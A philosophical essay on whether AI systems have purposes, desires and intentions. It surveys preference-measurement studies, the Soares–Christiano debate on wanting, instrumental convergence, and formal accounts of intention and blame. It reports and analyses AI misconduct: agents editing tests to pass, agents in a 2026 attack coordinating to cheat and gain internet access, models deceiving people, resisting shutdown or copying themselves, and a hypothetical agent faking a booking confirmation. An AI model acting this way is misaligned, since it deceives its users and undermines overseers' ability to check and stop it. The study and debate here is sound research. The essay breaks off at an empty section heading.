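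On this account, purposes of one's own arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". This might mean that the goal and the behaviour sustain each other, as they do when an animal looks for food. Eating keeps the animal alive, and only a living animal can go on looking for food. The chatbot's refusal has no such effect on the chatbot, because the network will keep running for as long as the company pays for the computers, whether or not anybody frightens the neighbour.

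Shea denies that an AI system acquires a purpose of its own as soon as it starts pursuing something its developer never wanted. Suppose that training rewards an agent for passing tests, and the agent learns to edit the tests. It now pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but editing tests doesn't sustain the agent in the way that eating sustains an animal, so on this view the goal isn't the agent's own.

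The weak point in Shea's argument is the word "imposed". Nobody deliberately imposed the goal of editing tests. Shea could reply that training imposed it, but then natural selection also imposed people's liking for sugar, since it is no more part of a person than training is part of a model. Breeders made foxes tame for their own reasons, yet a tame fox that comes to be stroked still seems to be doing what *it* wants. The origin of a purpose can't be what matters, so the argument has to rest on the link with the system's continued existence.

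Some human purposes also lack that link to survival. A hunger striker acts against their own survival, yet few purposes are more clearly a person's own. A defender of Shea's view could reply that only a being with a stake in its own survival can form such purposes. This is plausible, but it changes the claim to one about which kinds of system can have purposes of their own, and doesn't explain what makes the hunger striker's particular aim theirs.

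Whether current AI systems lack a link between success and continued operation is an empirical question, and the answer could change. Developers already keep and copy models that people like using, but so far they do this for their own reasons. An agent that earned money and spent it on the computers it runs on would be a harder case, because its success would keep it running.

Even if Shea is right, an imposed purpose may be as useful for predicting behaviour as any other. An agent that edits tests will do so whether the purpose is its own or imposed on it. The distinction matters more when people ask about the welfare of AI systems, and whether a frustrated goal is bad for the system itself.

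### The network, the character or the conversation

If there is a desire behind the refusal, something must have it. The trained network is an obvious candidate, since it produces every reply and stays the same between conversations. But a user might instruct the same network to play a villain who enjoys writing threatening letters. If the network itself wants the neighbour left in peace, it is strange that a paragraph of instructions can apparently make it want the opposite.

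The desire may belong to the character that the network plays. Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether such characters have beliefs, desires and intentions, and describe the view that the characters are only projections in the user's mind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends that view. He argues that there is no continuing thing with a mind that could be the character, because several models may help produce its replies within a single conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* challenges this argument by examining what personal identity would amount to for a language model.

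Birch's argument is strongest if a mind has to stay in one piece of hardware. If a company moves a conversation to another data centre halfway through, the second copy of the network reads the conversation so far and continues in the same manner. An interpretationist sees one continuous pattern of behaviour and has little reason to think the move matters. Chalmers therefore identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the conversation and its memory, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, the quasi-agent that declined to write the letter came into existence with the user's first message.

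Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character and compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks. For the ordinary assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower. For the evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher, although the probe had been trained only on the assistant's choices. A second probe, given only the text of the conversation and not Gemma's internal activity, still scored the harmful tasks lower.

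The characters therefore seem to share some machinery for representing a task as good, while differing over which tasks are good. The sharing is far from complete, since the probe's predictions for the evil character correlated with that character's choices at only 0.24. This is still better than assuming that it would choose as the assistant does, which gives a correlation of −0.15. Steering along the same direction worked on all six characters that Gilg and colleagues tried, and with open-ended questions it could make the evil character more evil. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters.

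This makes the network a poor candidate for the one who wants the neighbour left in peace. The network can favour things, somewhat as a brain can, but what it favours depends on the character. This doesn't settle whether the desire belongs to the character or to the conversation, which usually come and go together. The two differ when millions of people talk to the same assistant, which can be described either as one character in many conversations or as many agents with very similar desires. Most predictions will be the same either way, but the choice affects the count of how many beings could have their desires frustrated.

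### How stable are the preferences?

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea argues that agents need mechanisms to keep their goals from undermining one another. A person at a buffet, for example, may want both to eat a great deal and to be well thought of, and has to balance the two. Interpretationism already implies this requirement, because an interpreter has no basis for attributing desires if behaviour lacks any coherence. Representationalists have to add it, since a system could contain many inner goals that keep defeating each other. Both therefore have reason to ask how consistent a model's preferences are.

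Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put this question to 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models over and over which of two they preferred. They swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each one won. Then they looked for a single scale that would explain the choices. In the method they used, every outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and some random variation σ(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

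P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and each varies by one unit, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The closer the real choices come to these probabilities, the better a single scale describes the model.

More capable models fitted the scale better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the figure fell below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, over 60% of the time the largest models named the option they valued most. Some of the values were alarming. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated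 that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

One criticism is that a single scale may not capture a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random variation around one ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies, and found that it could not, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. For example, suppose a model ranks three options A > B > C on cost, B > C > A on safety, and C > A > B on fairness, and each consideration comes up a third of the time. The model will then choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. No single scale can describe this pattern, even though each of the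 three rankings is coherent.

People are often like this too, so it doesn't show that a model has no desires. But it makes exchange rates such as "ten lives for one" less trustworthy, because they assume a single scale of value.

The other main criticism is that a model gives up nothing by saying which outcome it prefers. Economists distinguish *stated* preferences from *revealed* ones, which are inferred from actual choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they express with their choices in detailed scenarios. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that those choices were hypothetical too. The way a question is asked also affects the answer, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that a forced choice between two options mixes real preferences with artefacts of the method.

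Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required equally long answers. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. With other features held equal, they chose a question whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome over one without that drawback only about one time in seven. The models largely agreed with one another about which kinds of question they preferred.

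As in the earlier study, more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences. But some of the weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues removed the models that did this most, the trend held on the questions by one measure of correlation, but largely disappeared on a set of professional tasks. They prefer the figures for all the models, since choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair when measuring coherence, but the cause matters to the question of desire, because a model that always picks the first option is not choosing between the tasks.

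Wang and colleagues also argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Developers don't seem to gain anything from a model that avoids dull work, for example. One of their strongest findings was that models preferred questions that invited the kind of text they write when free to write anything, which was mostly contemplative essays. This may show what Wang and colleagues call a taste for leisure. But a tendency to produce a certain kind of text would explain both the essays and the choice of questions, without anything we would naturally call a taste. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell when any of these preferences arose, because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training.

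### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Somebody who wants to save pandas will usually make some effort to do it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for a similar link between preference and effort in five leading models. It measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients in two ways, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. Each question was a separate query, so the agreement can't have come from a model remembering its earlier answers.

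When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, all five models recommended the one they had ranked higher, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is not very surprising, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I choose?" are similar questions. The models also refused to answer more often when they had ranked the recipients low. In three of the models, the reasons for refusing changed too. When the recipients were their favourites, these models nearly always said that giving is a personal decision, but they gave that reason in only about half of their refusals for the lowest-ranked recipients. The reason a chatbot gives for a refusal may therefore not fully explain it.

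The models' preferences had much less measurable effect on harder tasks. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better when the money went to recipients they had ranked highly, one tended to do worse, and two showed no effect. On long tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

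Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test on seven models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first confirmed that each model had a consistent ranking of outcomes, which predicted about 94% of its choices between new pairs. Then they told the model that it was in a writing competition, and that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other models, which didn't know about the sponsor, judged which piece was better.

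If the rankings reflected desires that motivate the models, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models had room to improve, because when Zhou and Ackerman told them to try harder, their pieces won 76.8% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an account of the same experiments, adds that the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than for no prize at all. It suggests that we should assume these models have no desires until somebody finds evidence that they do.

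Readers of that account suggested that the models may have realised the competition was invented. The experiments also had no human comparison, and a person might not write a better essay about bicycle lanes because a sponsor had promised to save 60 pandas. The models were instructed to focus solely on the topic, so an obedient writer might have ignored the prize. Still, the result is a serious problem for treating a consistent ranking as proof of a desire, because the ranking may show only that a model gives consistent answers to questions about what is better. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games played for money. Preferences estimated from models' answers did not reliably predict what happened in the final round, and the mismatch was most consistent for the model's own winnings.

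The result was different when the sponsor's project was harmful, such as research on biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups. The models sometimes refused to write anything, and the pieces they did write won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no sponsor. So the prize could affect the quality of the work, and an aversion to causing harm seems to have motivated the models even though their rankings of good outcomes did not.

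That makes the refused letter a better candidate for desire than any preference for pandas. A system that wants to prevent harm should have more than one way of doing so, and these models both refused and did worse work. But the refusals and the worse work could both be trained reactions to alarming words. One could test this by describing a harmless project in alarming language and a harmful one in bland language. If the models' work got worse only on the harmful project, that would suggest they were responding to the harm itself.

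## Whether competence at long tasks brings wanting with it

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued that AI systems would come to want things as they got better at long tasks. He meant "want" in the behavioural sense of returning to the same target whatever gets in the way. At the time, AI systems were poor at long tasks such as a large engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. They also didn't seem to want much, and Soares thought this was more or less the same fact.

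### The argument from obstacles

The argument has four premises:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody listed in advance.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to get round each obstacle and then turn back towards the same target.
3. A system that does this reliably wants the target in the behavioural sense.
4. The target need not be the one that training aimed at.

Soares borrowed an example from Yudkowsky to illustrate the third premise. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out the oranges somebody had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start to say that it did, whatever they thought was going on inside it.

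Some arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a project has 50 obstacles, and failing to get past even one ruins it. A system that gets past each obstacle 90% of the time finishes about one project in 200, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. To finish half, it has to get past each obstacle about 98.6% of the time. A developer who selects for finishing long tasks is therefore selecting strongly for the ability to get back on course.

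The third premise is close to a definition, and Soares admitted that the connection seemed almost tautological. The fourth is a separate claim. Soares gave less argument for it, relying mainly on the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that evolution shaped ancestors who had no concept of a gene, whereas a language model learns early in its training what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". Later training can build on those concepts, though Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Given both points, I think the fourth premise is a serious possibility but no longer something to expect by default.

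Yudkowsky and Soares kept the behavioural definition in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online resources, they write that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering the world towards certain sorts of outcomes. They add that this steering includes anticipating obstacles, which the 2023 definition did not require. A torpedo that only reacts to each turn of the ship would fit the older definition better than the newer one.

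In 2023 Soares wrote that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising. The book's resources are more cautious, saying only that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will "tend" to make them want things. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the institute's views, treats the third and fourth premises as separate claims about AI far more capable than people. It says such an AI is very likely to be goal-oriented, and also very likely to have the wrong goals.

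### Two senses of "want"

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the main objection in the discussion under Soares's essay. Suppose a system is very good at working out which action would produce the most of some quantity X, and you then ask it about Y. If it goes on working towards X, it wants X in a sense that should worry people. But it may plan for Y just as well as it planned for X. In that case, it still adapts to obstacles as Soares described, but its user can change the target by typing a different request.

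Suppose a couple ask an AI agent to book a hall for their wedding. The first hall is full and the second is too small, so the agent finds a third. In the behavioural sense, it wants to book a hall. But this doesn't mean it will resist if the couple call off the wedding.

Arguments that AI could take over depend on wants that people can neither control nor discover by testing. Christiano thought that Soares's argument switched between two senses of "want". In the weak sense, any agent that completes a long task wanted to complete it, almost by definition. In the strong sense, an agent that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures that stand in its way. Evidence that a system has wants in the weak sense does not show that it has them in the strong sense.

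Some readers defended Soares by arguing that one should first establish that systems which can do long tasks want things, and then ask whether people will be able to see and change what those systems want. A system that wanted only what its user asked for would be much safer, but it would still want something. One defender said that language models already wanted things when a suitable prompt and harness made them into agents. Christiano seemed to accept this as a description, but he denied that it supported the usual arguments about risk.

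I think the defenders are right about the word "want" and Christiano is right about the argument. Soares's essay ends with a warning that an agent of this kind will treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle. Whether it does depends on what it wants. The wedding agent's target might be to book a hall or to do whatever the couple currently ask. With either target, it makes the same phone calls until the couple cancel. After that, an agent with the first target has a reason to ignore the cancellation, while an agent with the second has a reason to stop. Success at the task, even a hard one, is therefore no evidence of which target the agent has.

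### A chess program, an oracle and a company

A chess program makes excellent long plans, but it does nothing if you overturn the board or refuse to move its pieces. One reader put this to Soares as a dilemma. If the program wants to win, knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict what it will do in the real world, and if the program doesn't want to win, AI can plan without wanting.

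Soares said that a chess program shows a certain amount of wanting, because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. But the program can only deal with obstacles that are moves in the game, so it can't respond if someone overturns the board. Its wanting extends only as far as the part of the world it can observe and act on. This weakens the inference from ability to danger, since a system could become extremely able within a narrow domain and still be indifferent to everything outside it. It is less reassuring about software agents, because the domain of an agent that runs commands on real computers may include the tests that check its work and the controls that limit its access.

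An oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, is a harder case for Soares. If it could answer "How do I build a fusion power plant?" with a complete plan, it would be good at long tasks without steering anything. Soares had argued elsewhere that no such plan could exist for a complicated project. If the project included 20 experiments, each with three possible results that called for different next steps, a plan covering every case would need 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. The oracle would have to recommend running another reasoning system that could respond to events, or ask to hear each result before advising on the next step. In the first case, you need to trust the other system. In the second, the oracle is in effect directing the project, and Soares thought that calling it an oracle would only give false reassurance.

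The natural answer is for someone to report each experiment's result to the oracle and ask for the best next step. Every reply could come from a system that aims only to answer the current question well. Together, the oracle and its questioner keep returning to the target, but the questioner can stop at any time.

Some readers replied that one should then examine the model together with the harness that keeps prompting it for its next step. Even if you find nothing that the model alone wants, you may find that the combined system stubbornly pursues one target, much as in the paperclip story in *Optimality is the tiger*. This reply seems correct, but it doesn't by itself answer Christiano, because a user can often change the harness's instructions as easily as a prompt. The combined system is worrying if nobody is watching it, or if it acts to keep its instructions from changing.

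A model's training might keep its wants short-term even on a long project. One reader imagined an AI that works towards a goal six months away while a person reviews one hour of its work at a time and rates how promising it looks. Such an AI might come to want the reviewer's approval for each hour's work and not care about the result after six months. It could be less effective than an AI trained on final results, but waiting six months for those results would make training very slow and expensive.

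A firm may spend ten years developing a drug although many of its employees mainly want to be paid. If a supplier fails or a chemist resigns, the firm finds another and keeps working on the drug. One reader offered companies as evidence that a system can reach long-term goals that its parts don't want. Another replied that the parts do want something relevant, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs.

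Both points seem right to me. A firm can't achieve anything unless its staff want something, but what they want can be much smaller and more immediate than what the firm achieves. The same could be true of an AI agent and the model inside it. The example also partly supports Christiano, since owners can usually get a firm to make a different product by changing what they pay people for.

### Looking back at the forecasts

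The exchange produced few checkable forecasts. Christiano asked what kind of task Soares thought AI would be unable to do without wanting things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such essays after AI had made research ten times faster. Another reader passed on Soares's answer to a similar question. Soares didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to come up with indirect ways of specifying what a superintelligent machine should value, such as basing its goals on what people would want if they knew more. But this would test original thinking, and a model could presumably fail the test while stubbornly pursuing some other target.

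One sceptic of Soares's argument gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI could write novels that judges who didn't know the author would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that AI could do it while remaining about as much of a tool as GPT-4. Another reader objected that nobody had defined what being a tool meant, and that this was almost the whole disagreement. Even if AI had clearly met the novel-writing test, therefore, the result would not have settled the dispute.

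More generally, Soares expected wanting to increase with ability at long tasks. By late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and within a single task they show much more of the behaviour that Soares described. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, repeats an account in which an agent in the Hugging Face break-in, stuck on an impossible task, began to explore its surroundings for ways to cheat.

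Breunig's main point is that companies train for this persistence. OpenAI describes the models behind its agents as "persistent, proactive intelligence" in a job advertisement, and a coding agent that often gave up early would disappoint its users. So the link between competence and wanting is partly a matter of choice. This is compatible with Soares's argument, since companies have a reason to train persistence because long tasks need it. But a company could also train its agents to stop and ask when the only way forward breaks a rule, and accept that they would finish fewer tasks.

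In 2023, Christiano thought that a system that earned high rewards in many different situations was especially likely to want reward, or something that had consistently accompanied reward in training. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent, although he doubted that long tasks had much to do with it. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

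That follows from what Christiano already thought in 2023, so it is not a conversion to Soares's view. His objection was that a user can redirect a system that merely plans well. If an agent wants a high score, the user's request no longer fully determines its target. An agent that books a wedding hall because that usually earns a good score might instead send the couple a convincing false confirmation, if it judged that this would score just as well. It might cheat in a similar way when asked to write a program or summarise a report, because it would still want a high score.

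There is less evidence of persistence across tasks than within them. In November 2025, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith reviewed cases in which models had deceived people, resisted being shut down or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Most of the models seemed to be pursuing goals evident from the prompt, familiar goals such as helpfulness, or just the completion of the task. In some cases, power or survival may have become an end in itself. Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, but warned that this could change quickly. He also complained that people who worry about AI tend to count its bad behaviour in new situations as evidence and ignore its good behaviour.

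Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that assessment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien point to groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, counts 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but formed large teams to cheat. Each agent wanting only to pass its own task could still explain much of this, because a trick that fooled the scoring program once might help all the others.

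To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give an agent work that has no score, tell it so clearly, and leave a grader where the agent can find it. If the agent wants only to do the work, it should have no interest in the grader. If it looks for the grader anyway, in task after task, that would be much better evidence that it wants a high score for its own sake. But the agent might not believe the instructions, so the test would need to include tasks where searching for the grader makes the work worse.

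The experiments on preferences described above found little that persists in this way, apart from an aversion to causing harm. That aversion is perhaps the clearest existing example of a target that a user cannot easily change, and developers made it that way on purpose. Christiano's test needs a small amendment, because a want that users cannot easily change may be a safety feature as long as the developer can still correct it.

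Skill at long tasks may also be the wrong ability to watch. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned but lack the ability to turn this into scheming. The missing ability is largely conceptual reasoning, the kind people use in philosophy, where nobody can run an experiment or write a proof. On this view, a model might work for days on a program, using failed tests to find its mistakes, without ever working out what it wants overall. The argument is speculative, but it would explain why persistence within tasks has grown so much faster than any sign of a settled long-term goal.

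### Do most goals favour the same means?

Soares's warning about shutdown does not require the agent to have any particular goal, because it relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Yudkowsky's article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates it with a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that somebody had built the machine for a purpose without knowing which one, because many different purposes could call for such a machine.

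Several theorems are attempts to make the claim exact, and a small example shows how such a proof can work. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single final outcome, and the right path leads to a hall with three doors, each of which leads to a different outcome. Suppose a goal gives each of the four outcomes a value drawn independently at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so going right is the best choice for three quarters of goals. With 99 doors, it would be the best choice for 99% of goals. If the left path stands for being switched off, staying on is the best choice for most goals.

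The result depends entirely on how one samples the goals. If the three outcomes behind the doors differ only in the colour of a carpet, agents with most goals will value them almost equally, and the share of goals that favour going right falls towards one half. Real goals are often like this, because people tend to value similar situations similarly. One critic argues that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often actual training produces them. If training nearly always produced agents that preferred the outcome on the left, hardly any of them would go right, however many doors there were.

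Defenders of the theorems have two answers to the complaint that the theorems are too far from practice. One is that some training methods provably approach the best possible behaviour if they run for long enough, so it is worth knowing what that behaviour would be. The other is that we can predict what a very able agent won't do. You may have no idea how Garry Kasparov will open a game, but you can be sure that he won't let you checkmate him in two moves. The comparison is limited, because we know that Kasparov wants to win, whereas instrumental convergence has to work when we don't know the agent's goal.

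Critics have also disputed particular convergent means, such as preserving one's current goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require this, because an agent that has given up a goal is no longer failing to pursue any goal it has. But if an agent cares now about what happens next year and knows that somebody plans to change its goals tomorrow, it still seems to have a reason today to prevent the change.

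The human case suggests that wants don't have to protect themselves. A reader of Soares's essay compared many of his own wants to a business that makes apple pies while they sell and closes when they don't, without struggling to survive. Another replied that the owner's deeper wants, such as money and status, last much longer and do protect themselves. The question for an AI agent is then whether it pursues its current task for the sake of some deeper want, as the owner makes pies for money.

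*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument for catastrophe. That argument requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity, not merely to find some extra resources useful.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (October 2026), Arepo goes further, arguing that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction, and doubting that anyone can repair the definition. On the best reading Arepo can find, the idea predicted AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. Arepo also thinks that forecasts of AI takeover still depend heavily on the idea, often implicitly, and criticises how people have applied it to the Hugging Face attack. In *It's worse* (2026), the economist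 Joshua Gans draws a very different lesson from the same attack. Gans had doubted that an AI would pursue a simple goal single-mindedly until it destroyed everyone, and had argued for waiting for evidence of harm. After reading the investigators' analysis, he decided that the evidence had come.

A defender can answer Arepo by dropping the claim about most possible goals and arguing from the pressures on real systems instead. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) takes this approach to a related question, whether AI systems will become more consistently goal-directed. An agent with circular preferences among three items might pay a pound for each swap, and after three swaps it would be back to its original item and three pounds poorer. This behaviour is logically possible, but the agent has an incentive to reform its preferences, and a developer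 who wants useful agents has a reason to train the behaviour out. Similar pressures could favour agents that gather tools and access, if those agents finish more tasks.

This version no longer claims to hold for almost any goal, but its predictions can be tested. If an agent has a task it can't finish offline, for example, we can predict that it will look for a way onto the internet and check whether it does. Developers can also test whether agents resist shutdown by interrupting them halfway through many different tasks, where it is safe to do so, and recording how often they try to carry on. A clearer instruction about when to stop may be enough if they resist only when stopping would leave the task unfinished. But if they resist even when the work is done, they want something that the task does not explain.

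## Intention, ill will and responsibility

An agent that wants to finish its task may harm somebody in the process, and people judging the harm usually ask whether anyone intended it. Suppose a medical supplier lets an AI system choose routes for its vans, and one van takes a narrow street and holds up an ambulance for four minutes. The patient in the ambulance is equally badly off whether the delay was the system's purpose, a step in its plan, a side effect it foresaw, or something it never considered.

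### Plans and side effects

The philosopher Michael Bratman described how people who intend a result commit themselves to a plan. A dispatcher who intends to get a parcel to the hospital by noon looks for a free van. She rules out anything that would interfere, such as sending her last van for repairs. She also keeps track of the parcel and sends another van if the first breaks down. She foresees that the journey will wear the tyres, but she doesn't intend it. She doesn't look for ways to wear them, and she does nothing about it if they come back as good as new.

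Someone who intends an end also intends the steps they take to reach it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. If it has to find beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off, it intends all three. An agent can therefore intend something harmful as a means to a harmless goal.

### Would it still take that route?

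Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple counterfactual test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues put the test as a comparison between the chosen action *a* and some alternative *b*. The agent intended outcome *o* if

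value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *o* guaranteed.

In other words, if the agent could have had *o* anyway, it would have had no reason to prefer *a*.

Suppose the routing system picks whichever route takes less time. Normally the narrow street takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 25, so the system picks the narrow street. It would still pick that street if doing so didn't delay the ambulance, or if the ambulance were going to be late anyway. The delay is therefore a side effect.

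On another day, the narrow street takes 30 minutes because of roadworks. Both routes lead to a bridge near a crash, and the police will close the bridge when the ambulance arrives, which would add another 15 minutes to the van's trip. Holding up the ambulance is now a means of getting the van across before the bridge closes.

Finally, suppose there are roadworks but no crash. Somebody has tampered with the system so that it counts a route as two minutes shorter for every minute the ambulance loses, which makes the delay an end in itself.

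| The delay is | Narrow street | Ring road | Narrow street, if it didn't delay the ambulance | Ring road, if the ambulance were late anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a side effect | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| a means | 30 | 40 | 45 | 25 |
| an end | 22 | 25 | 30 | 17 |

In all three cases the system takes the narrow street. If taking it didn't delay the ambulance, or if the ambulance were going to be late anyway, the system would switch to the ring road in the second and third cases but not in the first.

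The test can't show whether the system foresaw a side effect, because it would make the same choice whether it foresaw the delay and ignored it or never considered it. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that the system represented the ambulance, perhaps from its written reasoning.

The simple test also fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. Each death is worth 50 to him and jail is worth −200. If he puts the chance of jail at 10%, his expected loss from it is 20. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, since 50 is more than 20, and vice versa. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death. The solution is to suppose that both would die anyway. Louis would then have no reason to plant the bomb, and because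 he would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway, he intended both deaths.

Ward and colleagues found a different fault in the 2018 definition, which counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent thinks possible. For example, a recommendation program that aims to maximise viewing time does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues' version requires the agent to believe that its action affects the outcome.

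Neither definition specifies how finely to describe an outcome. In a well-known puzzle, somebody diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man as a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back to the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. Hitting him is now a means, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether his *death* is intended depends on whether the model treats the collision and the death as separate events, which a clever defendant could exploit. One remedy is the legal idea of indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Somebody who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if their deaths contribute nothing to the payout.

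Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted the model to what it was translating. Changing one fact in a prompt may also change other things that affect the model's response.

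### From ill will to negligence

Ill will, indifference and care differ in the weight an agent gives to somebody else's harm. Let *w* be the number of minutes the routing system would give up to spare the ambulance one minute. On a normal day, the system counts the narrow street as 20 + 4*w* minutes and the ring road as 25. If *w* is zero, the system is indifferent and takes the narrow street. It changes route only if *w* is above 1.25. With the tampered score, *w* is −2, so the system shows ill will in the behavioural sense, because it will accept a longer journey to delay the ambulance.

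Recklessness and negligence also depend on what the agent believes. A reckless agent knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk it should have noticed. Suppose *w* is 5, so the system gives ambulances a lot of weight, but it estimates only a 5% chance of meeting one. The expected cost of the narrow street is 20 + 4 × 5 × 0.05 = 21, so it goes that way. If the real chance is 50%, the expected cost is 30, and the system should have taken the ring road. It did harm because its information was bad, even though it gave the harm plenty of weight.

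For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to judge blame by the probability of harm that the agent *should* have assigned, rather than the one it did. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know that a drug is dangerous because he never read the leaflet. Blame then depends on how much the action raised the chance of harm, with some allowance if the alternative was burdensome. Before that allowance, the van's blame would be 0.05 by its own estimate and 0.5 by the one it should have had.

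None of these calculations requires feelings. A system can be indifferent or reckless if it represents a harm and gives it too little weight. It can even have ill will in the behavioural sense, if it tries different ways to harm a person even when this hinders its other goals. Hatred or spite, as people experience them, would require more than this behaviour. Negligence requires neither feelings nor awareness of the risk, but it assumes a standard of care the agent could have met. If a routing program has no way to find out about ambulances, it makes more sense to ask whether the people who built and installed it were negligent.

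### An attack that the model itself called harmful

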